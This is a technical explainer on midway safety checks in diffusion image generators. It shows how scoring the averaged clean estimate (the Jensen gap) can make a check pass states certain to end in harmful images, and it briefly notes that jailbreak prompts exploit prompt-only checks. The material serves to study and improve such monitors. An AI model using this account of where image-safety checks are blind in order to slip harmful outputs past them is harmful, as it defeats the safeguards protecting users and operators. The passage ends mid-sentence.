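# Safety checks that score an averaged prediction instead of the actual output

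## What a safety check sees before an output is finished

A safety check on a generative model scores an output for harm, and blocks or alters it when the score is too high. Many checks wait for the finished output. Others run while the image, driving plan or computer task is still in progress, so they score a forecast of the result. In diffusion models, the dominant technique for image generation, the most readily available forecast is an average over all the images that the process could still produce. This average can look harmless even when some of the images in it are harmful.

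A safety check might run when an image generator has completed 15 of its 50 steps on a prompt for a street protest at night. At that point, the generator holds a grid of numbers that would look mostly like television static, and the remaining 35 steps could turn it into a crowd with banners or a close-up of a beating. The check has to help decide whether the run should continue. Running an ordinary image classifier on the static is little help, because *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that such classifiers perform close to random guessing on noisy intermediate images. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) instead checks the generator's current prediction of the finished picture. It runs two existing detectors on that prediction, NudeNet (which looks for nudity) and OpenAI's moderation service, and combines their results into one weighted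 score. A score above 0.5 counts as unsafe. The usefulness of that score depends on what kind of picture the prediction is.

### From noise to a picture

Diffusion training begins by damaging clean images. The training code takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently from a bell curve for each number in the image. The schedules $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much image and how much noise the mixture $x_t$, called the noisy state, contains at time $t$. The image is nearly intact at small $t$ and almost gone at the largest $t$. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$, plus the prompt in text-to-image systems, and learns to predict either the noise or the clean image. The two choices are equivalent because, given $x_t$, each determines the other.

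Generation runs the process backwards from pure noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) breaks each step into two parts. The network first estimates the clean image from the current noisy state. The sampler then moves part of the way toward that estimate and adds a little fresh noise, which produces a slightly less noisy state. The original method typically needs 1,000 steps, though many systems now use far fewer (hence the 50 above). Early steps settle the overall structure, and later ones add the detail.

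Most text-to-image systems run diffusion on latents instead of pixels. During training, an encoder compresses each image into a smaller array, the latent. At the end of generation, a decoder turns the last latent into pixels. The formulas are the same for images and latents, so $x_t$ can stand for either.

Flow matching, the other common design, trains the network to predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy state moves between data and noise. It generates an output by following that velocity back to the data. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) derives both designs, for Gaussian noise, from the same conditional expectation of $x_0$ given $x_t$, so conclusions about the predictions of one also apply to the other.

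### Why the network predicts an average

The training loss is squared error. Fix one noisy state $x_t$ and suppose that the network answers with some image $c$. Many different clean images could have led to this $x_t$ under different draws of noise, and the expected loss over them splits into two terms:

$$E\big[\|x_0 - c\|^2 \mid x_t\big] = \big\|c - E[x_0 \mid x_t]\big\|^2 + E\big[\|x_0 - E[x_0 \mid x_t]\|^2 \mid x_t\big]$$

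The second term does not contain $c$, so no choice of $c$ can reduce it. The first term is zero exactly when $c = E[x_0 \mid x_t]$. The best possible network therefore returns the posterior mean, the probability-weighted average of all the clean images that fit the noisy state. More data or a larger network would only bring the prediction closer to this average.

Suppose, for example, that a pixel is black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability in the training images, and that the noise is so heavy that $x_t$ carries almost no information. Guessing black or white gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so 2 on average. Guessing mid-grey (0) gives an error of 1 every time. Training therefore pushes the network to predict grey, even though the pixel is never grey in the training images.

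The posterior mean has a second expression, Tweedie's formula, which gets to the average without listing the candidate images. Write $p_t$ for the probability density of noisy states at time $t$. The gradient of its logarithm points toward more probable noisy states (the literature calls this gradient "the score", which has nothing to do with a harm score). The formula is

$$E[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\Big(x_t + \sigma_t^2 \,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\Big)$$

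The density $p_t$ is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on $\alpha_t x_0$ for each clean image $x_0$. Differentiating its log gives $\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = E[(\alpha_t x_0 - x_t)/\sigma_t^2 \mid x_t]$, and solving for $E[x_0 \mid x_t]$ gives Tweedie's formula.

An ideally trained noise predictor outputs $-\sigma_t$ times this gradient. In practice, then, the computation is just the forward noising formula solved for $x_0$, with the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$ in place of the true noise:

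$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t \hat\varepsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

This is the clean estimate. Computing it takes one network call, which the sampler makes anyway, so a check only adds the steps of decoding the estimate and running the classifier. For models that predict a velocity, *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for general schedules. On the usual straight-line schedule, with $\alpha_t = 1 - t$ and $\sigma_t = t$, it reduces to $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is the predicted velocity.

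For the black-or-white pixel, Tweedie's formula gives $\hat{x}_0 = \tanh(\alpha_t x_t / \sigma_t^2)$. Suppose the pixel is white, the noise on it is zero, so that $x_t = \alpha_t$, and the schedule satisfies $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$. Early in generation, at $\alpha_t = 0.3$, the estimate is 0.10, slightly lighter than mid-grey. At $\alpha_t = 0.7$ it is 0.74, and at $\alpha_t = 0.95$ it is almost exactly white.

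Averaging whole pictures in the same way produces blur. The average keeps what the candidate images share, such as a dark sky or a mass of people in the lower half, and smears together the parts that differ, such as faces, hands and what somebody is holding. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much survives at an early step. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, trained a diffusion model on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and compared its one-step estimates with the true data points. The estimates were fairly accurate at low noise but degraded into what the paper calls random predictions at the noisiest of the 100 time steps. Sakurai and colleagues are more hopeful about images. They concede that fine details may be unreliable at high noise but hold that the estimate already shows the emerging global content. Both positions are plausible, since a photograph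 has coarse structure that a toy mixture lacks. A blurred estimate may well be enough to catch harm in a picture's composition, but it may be much less useful for catching harm in a detail.

Real systems also depart from the textbook average, partly because the network is never perfectly trained. Text-to-image models usually strengthen the effect of the prompt with classifier-free guidance. They predict the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then extrapolate along the difference. A clean estimate built on the extrapolated noise is no longer exactly a posterior mean. In a latent system, the classifier receives the decoded average latent, which differs from the average of the decoded images because the decoder is nonlinear. Despite these departures, the estimate is still a single image representing many possible outputs, rather than a sample of what the generator will produce.

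### Before, during and after generation

A check can run on the prompt, the unfinished generation or the finished image. Prompt checks take little compute and stop a bad request before generation starts. But as Yang and colleagues note, a prompt that seems safe can still produce an unsafe image, and jailbreak prompts exploit this. Checking the finished image avoids that problem but requires running the full generation first.

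A large commercial system can do without a check midway through generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that refuses violating requests before they reach the image generator, and a monitor that screens both the text and images going in and the final image before the user sees it. The card describes no check in between. OpenAI tested these safeguards together on prompts that its staff had designed to produce violating images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two model variants tested, 77.0 percent of the prompts ended in a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and an unsafe image got through in 1.09 percent. These figures do not separate what the early refusals caught from what the final check caught, but they set a standard for a midway check, which has to offer something that a final check cannot.

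One benefit of checking early is saved compute. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) stopped flagged generations after step 15 of 50 on five image generators, which cut the running time of those generations by 61 to 72 percent. On SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, the median time fell from 6.6 seconds to 1.9, and on the slower Z-Image it fell from 62 seconds to 23. Their detector uses the generator's internal activations rather than a clean estimate, but most of the saving comes from stopping early, so a clean-estimate check at the same step should save nearly as much.

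Early stopping saves computation only on the runs that the check stops. If a service stops one request in a hundred and saves 70 percent of the computation on it, the total saving is 0.7 percent, minus the computation used to check the other ninety-nine. Early stopping also ends some legitimate requests. On harmless prompts chosen because they resemble unsafe ones, Li and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 5.27 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.25 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

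The stronger reason to check early is that the system can still steer an unfinished image away from unsafe content, whereas rejecting a finished one means refusing the request or starting afresh. Han and Lee train a small control network that subtracts the component pointing toward unsafe content from the noise prediction, more strongly at some steps than at others. Sakurai and colleagues detect the first step at which the clean estimate comes too close to a prohibited concept, adjust the numerical representation of the prompt to reduce the resemblance, and restart from the same initial noise. Both designs aim to give the user a safe picture where a filter would have returned nothing.

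Steering has to happen early, though. In experiments reported in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), images largely kept the characteristics set in the early steps even when the prompt was changed partway through generation. This favors checking early, when the most can still be changed but the clean estimate is blurriest.

### Four numbers a check could use

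$X$ is the finished output, which is still random given the current noisy state, and $h$ is the harm score, the number that a classifier or a cost function assigns to an output. A completion is one possible finished output, and a rollout is a run from the current state to the end, made to inspect the result. At step 15, a check could in principle use any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Definition | What it takes |
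|---|---|---|
| Plug-in score | $h(E[X \mid x_t])$, the harm score of the average | One clean estimate, scored once |
| Expected harm | $E[h(X) \mid x_t]$, the average of the harm scores | Many rollouts, each scored, or a model trained to predict the result |
| Tail risk | The average of $h(X)$ over the worst share of completions, such as the worst 5 percent (conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR) | The same, with more rollouts, because only the worst ones count |
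| Harm score of the realized output | $h(x)$ for the one output $x$ that the run produces | Finishing the run |

Suppose the operator finishes the protest picture 1,000 times from the same noisy state, and a yes-or-no classifier marks 30 of the results as violent. Expected harm is 0.03, which equals the probability of harm because the score is yes or no. The worst 5 percent are 50 pictures, of which 30 are violent, so the tail risk at that level is 0.6. The realized output scores 0 or 1, depending on which completion the user gets. The plug-in score cannot be calculated from the 1,000 verdicts because it is the classifier's verdict on a different picture, an average of the 1,000 that may resemble none of them. The difference between expected harm and the plug-in score is the Jensen gap.

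With a yes-or-no score, tail risk is expected harm on a different scale. If the probability of harm is $p$ and the worst share is $\beta$, tail risk equals $p/\beta$, capped at 1. With graded scores, two states can have the same expected harm but different tail risk. For example, expected harm is 0.03 both when every completion scores 0.03 and when 3 percent of completions score 1 and the rest score 0, but tail risk at 5 percent is 0.03 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. An operator who worries about rare and severe outcomes therefore has reason to prefer tail risk.

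The plug-in score is so common because it takes less computation. Jain and colleagues describe the substitution for rewards, which are scores for wanted properties rather than unwanted ones. Estimating the expected reward takes several rollouts from the current state, so many methods use the reward of the posterior mean instead. In the running example, each rollout from step 15 takes 35 further steps. Checking one image with twenty rollouts therefore takes 700 steps, as many as generating fourteen complete images.

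Some samplers add no fresh noise during sampling. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes one of this kind as the default for flow-matching models. The noisy state then determines the output, so expected harm, tail risk and the harm score of the realized output are all the same number. The plug-in score still differs from them because it uses the clean estimate, which the training loss makes an average over every clean image that fits the noisy state, even though the sampler will produce only one image. A single rollout would give the exact harm score, but it would take as much computation as finishing the image.

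## Why the score of an average misstates the risk

Jensen's inequality, published in 1906, applies to convex functions, which curve upward, such as the square. The average of a convex function's values is never smaller than the function's value at the average. Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg (2017) study the difference between these two quantities for both convex and non-convex functions in *Bounds on the Jensen gap, and implications for mean-concentrated distributions*. Harm scores are usually not convex, so scoring the average prediction can overstate or understate the risk.

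Write $m$ for the posterior mean $E[X \mid x_t]$. The Jensen gap is

$$J = E[h(X) \mid x_t] - h(m)$$

The plug-in score understates the risk when $J$ is positive, so the check may pass a dangerous state. If $J$ is negative, the score overstates the risk and the check may stop a harmless run.

### How the size of the gap depends on the score

If the score is linear, $h(x) = a \cdot x + b$, then $E[h(X)] = a \cdot m + b = h(m)$, so the gap is zero however much the completions differ. For example, the average brightness of a picture is a linear score, so the brightness of a blurred average of a thousand pictures is exactly the average of their brightnesses.

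When the output is a single number and $h(x) = x^2$, the gap is $E[X^2] - m^2$. This is the variance of $X$, so the gap grows with the spread of the completions.

Most classifiers are neither linear nor quadratic, but any smooth score looks quadratic if one stays close enough to $m$. The Taylor expansion around $m$ is

$$h(X) \approx h(m) + \nabla h(m) \cdot (X - m) + \tfrac{1}{2}(X - m)^\top H (X - m)$$

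where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $h$ at $m$. The middle term averages to zero because $X - m$ does. What remains is

$$J \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H \Sigma)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance, the matrix that describes how the completions spread around $m$, and the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For $x^2$ the Hessian is 2, and the formula returns the variance. Because the formula multiplies $H$ by $\Sigma$, uncertainty adds to the gap only in directions in which the score curves. In the picture of the night protest, uncertainty about what a man in the front row is holding may add a lot, while uncertainty about the colour of the banners adds nothing if the classifier ignores banner colour.

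*Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the plug-in score as a first-order Taylor approximation, which means dropping the half-trace term and all later terms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same substitution in *DGSolver*, a method for restoring damaged images, and also call the error a Jensen gap.

*Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) derives a limit on the gap from the curvature of $h$. If the slope of $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the gap is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. Diffusion posterior sampling, an influential guidance method, has a related bound.

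The analysis above doesn't help much with a yes-or-no score. Such a score is constant on each side of the boundary between harmless and harmful, and jumps at the boundary. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the half-trace formula gives a gap of zero. The true gap can be as large as 1, because expected harm can be anything from 0 to 1 while the plug-in score must be either 0 or 1. The gap reaches 1 when every completion is harmful but their average is harmless.

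Real classifiers usually produce a smooth score, but it can rise steeply. Suppose the completions lie at −1 and +1 with equal chance, and the score rises from 0 to 1 around 0.5, following $h(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)})$. Expected harm is almost exactly 0.5. The average of the completions is 0, where the score is 0.00005, so the gap is also about 0.5. The half-trace formula gives a gap of only 0.009, because the score is nearly flat at 0. The smoothness bound on the gap is 19, which is useless because the score never exceeds 1.

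A better bound for yes-or-no scores uses the distance $r$ from the average to the nearest point where the verdict changes. In one dimension, the upper bound that Gao and colleagues prove then reduces to the variance divided by $r^2$. The plug-in score is therefore fairly trustworthy when the spread of the completions is small compared with $r$. However, a wide spread does not guarantee a large gap. Gao and colleagues point out that the sine function has a gap of zero for every distribution that is symmetric around zero, however wide.

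### A pixel with two possible values

The black-or-white pixel, which is −1 or +1 with equal chance, makes the error easy to compute exactly. Without the time subscripts on $\alpha$ and $\sigma$, its posterior mean is

$$m = \tanh(\alpha x_t / \sigma^2)$$

The posterior mean $m$ is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, so the probability of +1 is $(1 + m)/2$. The posterior variance is $1 - m^2$. Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, analyse the same example with a general pair of values.

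Suppose first that both values, −1 and +1, are harmful, and that the check flags anything with $|x|$ above 0.5. The values could represent two different violent pictures whose average is a harmless smear. Every run ends in harm, so expected harm is 1 in every state. But at $x_t = 0$ the posterior mean is 0, so the plug-in score is also 0. The check passes a state that is certain to end in harm, and its score understates the expected harm by 1.

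The check makes this mistake whenever $|m|$ is at most 0.5, which means whenever $|x_t|$ is at most $c = 0.549\,\sigma^2/\alpha$. Half of the noisy states come from a Gaussian centred on $\alpha$ and half from one centred on $-\alpha$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the share of states that the check wrongly passes is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \alpha}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-c - \alpha}{\sigma}\right)$$

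The table shows this share for the usual schedule, $\alpha^2 + \sigma^2 = 1$, in which $\alpha^2$ rises from 0 to 1 during generation. The last column is for a variant in which only +1 is harmful.

| $\alpha^2$ | Average posterior variance | Both values harmful: states wrongly passed | Only +1 harmful: runs ending at +1 that the check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 88% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 51% | 57% |
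| 0.5 | 0.45 | 27% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 3% | 4% |

In that variant the check flags anything above 0.5. A posterior mean of 0.5 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of +1, so the check passes states with up to a 75 percent probability of harm. The operator set the threshold to separate harmless pictures from harmful ones and probably did not intend to accept three-to-one odds of harm. Rarer harm is even harder to detect. If 3 percent of the completions are at +1 and the rest are at −1, the average is −0.94, close to the −1 of a state with no risk.

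A lower threshold would fix this particular check. Flagging every posterior mean above −0.98 would catch every state with more than a 1 percent probability of harm. But lowering the threshold does not work in general when harmful values lie on both sides of a harmless one. Suppose the two original values are both harmful, and the training data also contains a harmless third value, 0, that is as common as each of them. Under heavy noise, a state at $x_t = 0$ leaves all three values about equally likely, so the probability of harm is about two thirds. Under light noise, the same $x_t$ makes the harmless value nearly certain. The posterior mean is 0 in both cases, so no threshold on the mean alone can distinguish them.

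The error changes sign if only the middle is harmful and the check flags values of $|x|$ up to 0.5. No run can end there, so expected harm is always 0, but the check raises an alarm whenever the average falls there. The check wrongly passed these same states when both values were harmful, so the false alarm rates are again 88, 51, 27 and 3 percent. At $x_t = 0$ the gap is −1. A filter that blocks pictures of one person could make this mistake if the average of two other faces resembled that person. An averaged traffic forecast can also trigger a collision warning by placing a car where none of its possible manoeuvres would take it.

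### When features become fixed

The errors in the table shrink as $\alpha^2$ grows because the posterior variance shrinks. When both values are harmful, the check is wrong in exactly those states where the variance, $1 - m^2$, is at least 0.75. By $\alpha^2 = 0.8$, the noisy state is usually enough to identify the pixel's value, so the posterior puts nearly all its probability on that value.

Physicists have studied this transition, partly because it resembles how a cooling magnet settles on one direction. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) uses the same two values, −1 and +1. While $\alpha$ is below about 0.64 ($\alpha^2$ below 0.41), a standard stochastic sampler pulls the state back toward the middle. Above that level, the middle is unstable, and small random fluctuations push the run toward one value or the other. Causin and Marta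 place a related transition at $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, where the distribution of noisy states changes from one peak to two. The thresholds differ because the sampler's pull depends on the sampler and schedule, while the shape of the distribution depends only on the data and the amount of noise.

In images, the class becomes fixed much earlier than a single pixel does. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) tested this by cloning in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*. They stopped a run partway, continued it twice with independent noise, and used a classifier to check whether the two finished images belonged to the same class. Each of their image sets contained two classes, such as pandas and seashores. The probability of agreement rose from 0.5 for early clones to 1 for late ones, at about the time their theory predicted for this transition, which they call speciation.

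Two completions of the same pixel state agree with probability one minus half the average posterior variance, which is 55 percent at $\alpha^2 = 0.1$, 77.5 percent at 0.5 and 97 percent at 0.8. In an idealised mixture of two Gaussian clusters, Biroli and colleagues place speciation at an agreement of about 77.5 percent, the same as for the pixel at $\alpha^2 = 0.5$. For real images, they predict that speciation comes when $\alpha^2$ is about $1/\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction in which it varies most. Their measured values put it near 0.13 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and near 0.017 for LSUN (photographs of scenes). Speciation can come at such low $\alpha^2$ because the difference between two classes usually involves many pixels, and weak evidence from each adds up.

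So the table is too pessimistic about the broad content of a picture if one reads its values of $\alpha^2$ literally. It may still be a fair guide to small details, because fewer pixels carry evidence of them. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, prove that for mixtures of well-separated clusters, a sampler chooses among coarse groups first, then finer ones. The time between choices grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the distances between groups to the distances within them. Raya and Ambrogioni found indirect evidence in trained image models. When they skipped the early part of generation and started from fresh noise at a later step, image quality stayed roughly constant until the starting point passed a critical time, then fell sharply. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same phases in diffusion models that handle discrete symbols instead of continuous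 numbers.

For text-to-image systems, the most detailed timetable comes from Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They started a run with a plain prompt such as a photo of a person, switched partway to a prompt that added a concept, such as old age, and asked a vision-language model whether the concept appeared in the finished image. They did this for about 800 concept descriptions on five generators:

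- Style, weather, season and time of day became fixed early.
- Age and gender became fixed around the middle.
- Accessories usually came last. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a switch near the middle of the run still added an accessory about half the time.

Newer rectified-flow generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, fixed most concepts earlier than older diffusion models did. Odd combinations, such as a horse in a living room, also became fixed earlier than ordinary ones, such as a cat in the same room. These results measure how long a new prompt can still change the picture, which differs slightly from how much the completions vary under one prompt. Still, if a knife in someone's hand behaves like an accessory, a check in the first third of the run will often score an average of pictures with and without the knife.

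A high posterior variance also limits checks that avoid averaging. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) trained classifiers directly on noisy versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to answer four yes-or-no questions about simple properties such as edge density and colour saturation. By time step 750, when the noise was heavy, all four classifiers were within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. The noisy state at that point contains almost no information about these properties, so even a perfect calculation of expected harm would return roughly the same base rate for every run.

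The gap is harder to measure on a full-size generator, because nobody can compute the exact expected score there. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) derives the corresponding error for guidance, which uses the gradient of a reward instead of the reward itself. The plug-in gradient misses the part of the reward that is nonlinear across the completions. For a smooth reward, this part vanishes at low noise, but it can be large when the completions form several modes. In a two-dimensional test with a known answer, the plug-in gradient pointed further from the correct direction as the noise grew. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, one guided step at high noise raised a human-preference score less than half as much as one at low noise, which fits the theory, though other causes could contribute.

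*Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) reports more encouraging results. On 1,000 prompts, the scores of early clean estimates correlated with the scores of the finished images at 0.68 for PickScore, which predicts human preferences, and 0.72 for CLIP score, which measures the match with the prompt. At a later step, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.88. Early estimates therefore predict overall quality and content to some extent, but a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance in the final score unexplained. Correlation is also unaffected by constant error, so a plug-in score that was always 0.3 too low would correlate perfectly with the true score and still pass harmful states.

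### Errors with other causes

A check that fails midway through generation may be failing for reasons other than the Jensen gap. The network's clean estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is only an approximation to the posterior mean $m$, so the total error has two parts:

$$E[h(X)] - h(\hat{x}_0) = \big(E[h(X)] - h(m)\big) + \big(h(m) - h(\hat{x}_0)\big)$$

The first bracket is the Jensen gap. The second comes from an imperfect denoiser, and better training can shrink it. Near a boundary between classes, a network with a low overall error may still be wrong along the direction that separates them. Causin and Marta show that, to a first approximation, only the component of the prediction error along the direction about to split shifts the moment of speciation. In their tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, small networks failed to separate the classes at all even though their total error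 was low.

A classifier can also misjudge blurred inputs because its training data contained only sharp pictures. This error is part of the Jensen gap as defined here, since $h$ is whatever the classifier outputs. Retraining the classifier on blurred pictures could teach it to recognise a blurred weapon, but would not help when the average shows no weapon.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) show both problems together in *Semantic Detour Flow*. They used an image generator that receives the desired class as an input, so the class of the result is hardly in doubt. At the first step from pure noise, they passed the clean estimate to a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It named the right class 0.1 percent of the time, the same rate as random guessing. As in the example of the pixel with two harmful values, but now with real images, the average did not show a property that nearly every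 completion shares.

Dao and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates DINOv2 features, which are numerical descriptions of image content from a separately trained network, and the classifier was right 99.8 percent of the time. The derivation of the gap suggests that this is because the classifier's class scores are linear functions of these features, so the score of an average equals the average of the scores. This does not hold for averaged pixels, because the mapping from pixels to features is highly nonlinear.

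Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, report a much milder result on portraits of celebrities. They added noise to real photographs and used an ordinary classifier to judge whether each face was female. Its accuracy on the noisy images fell to chance within the first quarter of the noise steps, but stayed high on one-step clean estimates of the same images. Its gradients were also steadier on the clean estimates, though less steady than those of a classifier trained with noise. Portraits are probably a favourable case, since an average of similar faces is still a face. The result suggests that the damage from blur depends heavily on the subject and the amount of noise, so a single figure for all image checks would mean little.

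Deterministic samplers introduce a different error, because the clean estimate still averages over endings that the run can no longer reach. In the pixel example, a deterministic run that is above zero stays above zero and ends at +1. If $x_t = 0.3$ at $\alpha^2 = 0.1$, the posterior mean is 0.105, which corresponds to a 55 percent probability of +1, but this run is certain to end at +1. If only +1 is harmful, the true harm is 1 and the plug-in score is 0.

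Even a linear score is inaccurate here. The score $h(x) = x$ gives 0.105 for the estimate but 1 for the finished pixel, because the estimate is no longer the average of what this sampler can produce from this state. Kim makes the same distinction for gradients. With a linear reward, the gradient from following one deterministic path to its end differs from the gradient from the posterior average, and for Gaussian data the ratio of their sizes grows without limit as the noise increases.

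Switching to a deterministic sampler does not change how often the pixel check fails when both values are harmful. In the ideal case, as Causin and Marta note, deterministic and stochastic samplers produce the same distribution of noisy states at every noise level, so the 88, 51, 27 and 3 percent in the table apply to both. But twenty rollouts from one state, which would show a range of endings with a stochastic sampler, all return the same image with a deterministic one. Li and Chen avoid this in their experiments by adding noise to a finished sample and denoising it again, which gives varied results with either sampler. The variety shows how much the noise has erased, but the original deterministic run still had only one possible ending.

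## The approximation in diffusion posterior sampling

Scoring the clean estimate first became standard in repairing damaged images. In 2022, Hyungjin Chung and four colleagues introduced diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which lets an ordinary diffusion model remove blur from a photograph or reconstruct a picture from incomplete measurements without retraining. Later guidance methods replaced the measurement with a classifier or a reward and kept the rest of the procedure, including its central approximation.

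The starting point is a measurement

$$y = A(x_0) + n$$

where $A$ is a known operation, such as blurring, and $n$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_y$. Many different pictures could have produced the same $y$. The aim is to draw from the distribution $p(x_0 \mid y)$, which favours pictures that are common in the training data and also explain the measurement. This distribution is also called a posterior, but it conditions on the measurement, whereas the posterior mean $E[X \mid x_t]$ conditions on the noisy state.

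### One evaluation in place of an integral

To produce such pictures, a diffusion sampler has to follow the gradient

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The pretrained network supplies the first term. The second needs the likelihood of the measurement given a noisy state, which is an average over all completions:

$$p(y \mid x_t) = \int p(y \mid x_0)\, p(x_0 \mid x_t)\, dx_0 = E\big[p(y \mid X) \mid x_t\big]$$

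Computing this integral would take many rollouts at every step. DPS evaluates the likelihood once, at the clean estimate:

$$p(y \mid x_t) \approx p(y \mid \hat{x}_0)$$

*Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the approximation in diffusion posterior sampling as replacing the whole distribution of completions with a single point at its mean. This approximation is the plug-in score with $h(x) = p(y \mid x)$, and its error is the Jensen gap.

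One guided step then runs as follows:

1. The network predicts the noise in $x_t$, and the sampler computes $\hat{x}_0$.
2. The sampler takes its usual step to a slightly less noisy state $x'_{t-1}$.
3. It applies $A$ to the clean estimate and computes the squared mismatch $\|y - A(\hat{x}_0)\|^2$.
4. It differentiates the mismatch with respect to $x_t$, which means backpropagating through both $A$ and the network.
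5. It subtracts a multiple of that gradient: $x_{t-1} = x'_{t-1} - \zeta_t \nabla_{x_t} \|y - A(\hat{x}_0)\|^2$.

*Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) notes that the backpropagation can add a lot of time and memory, and that the approximation may become inaccurate near the noisiest steps. In principle the noise level $\sigma_y$ and the schedule determine the step size $\zeta_t$, but in practice users tune it to keep sampling stable.

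### The published error bound

Chung and colleagues also gave a bound on the error. *HybridLinker* (2025), a method for designing parts of molecules, restates it as

$$J \le \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_y^2}}\; e^{-1/(2\sigma_y^2)}\; \|\nabla A\|\; m_1$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, $\|\nabla A\|$ is the most that $A$ can stretch a small change in the image, and $m_1$ is the average distance between a completion and the clean estimate. The bound holds because the likelihood can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. The average likelihood over completions therefore differs from the likelihood at the clean estimate by at most that rate times $m_1$.

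The published leading constant is too small when the measurement is precise. In one dimension, the steepest slope of a Gaussian density is $e^{-1/2}/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_y^2)$, or about $0.24/\sigma_y^2$. The published constant equals this only at $\sigma_y = 1$. As $\sigma_y$ approaches zero, the steepest slope grows without limit, while the published constant falls to zero.

The black-or-white pixel is a counterexample to the published bound. In a noisy state that leaves −1 and +1 equally likely, the clean estimate is 0. If the pixel is measured directly with $\sigma_y = 0.1$ and the reading is $y = 1$, the true likelihood is about 2.0, because half of the completions match the reading exactly and the density at an exact match is 4.0. The plug-in likelihood is below $10^{-21}$, because a grey pixel would almost never give a reading of 1. The gap is therefore about 2, but the published bound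 is less than $10^{-21}$. With the correct slope the bound becomes 24, which holds but is too loose to be very informative.

Even a corrected bound would limit only the error in the likelihood, while the sampler uses the gradient of the log-likelihood. The bound would also be loosest at the start of generation, when the completions vary most and $m_1$ is largest. And it would cover only one noisy state at a time, so it would not limit how far the finished pictures are from the distribution that the method is supposed to sample.

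### Linear measurements still leave a gap

The approximation can be inaccurate even when the measurement is linear, though some later work treats this case as safe. Cropping, blurring with a fixed kernel and lowering the resolution are all linear. For a linear $A$, the average measurement equals the measurement of the average, $E[AX] = Am$, but the likelihood is still nonlinear in the image because it contains the exponential of a squared distance. The pixel example also had a linear measurement, the pixel plus noise.

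The DPS approximation is inexact even when the data are Gaussian. With posterior covariance $\Sigma$, the exact likelihood is a Gaussian density for $y$ with mean $Am$ and covariance $\sigma_y^2 I + A\Sigma A^\top$. DPS uses the same mean but omits $A\Sigma A^\top$, the term for uncertainty about the finished picture, so it treats every mismatch between $y$ and $Am$ as stronger evidence than it is. For a single number with variance 1, at $\alpha_t^2 = \sigma_t^2 = 0.5$, the posterior variance is 0.5. If $\sigma_y = 0.1$, the DPS gradient is 51 times too large.

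One family of methods restores the missing spread by replacing the completions with a Gaussian that has the same mean. Chang and colleagues point out that this can cause a large bias when the completions form several modes. In the pixel example, a reading of $y = 0$ is practically impossible because every completion is at −1 or +1, yet a Gaussian with the right mean and variance makes 0 the most likely reading. DPS also makes 0 the most likely reading and gives it a density ten times higher than the Gaussian does.

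Chang and colleagues themselves write that for linear measurements with Gaussian noise, the gradient for the posterior follows directly from the unconditional one. That is right when the measurement covers the whole image with equal noise everywhere. In that case $x_t$ and $y$ are two noisy copies of one picture, and a sampler can merge them into a single, cleaner copy and denoise that. For the pixel, this gives the exact answer

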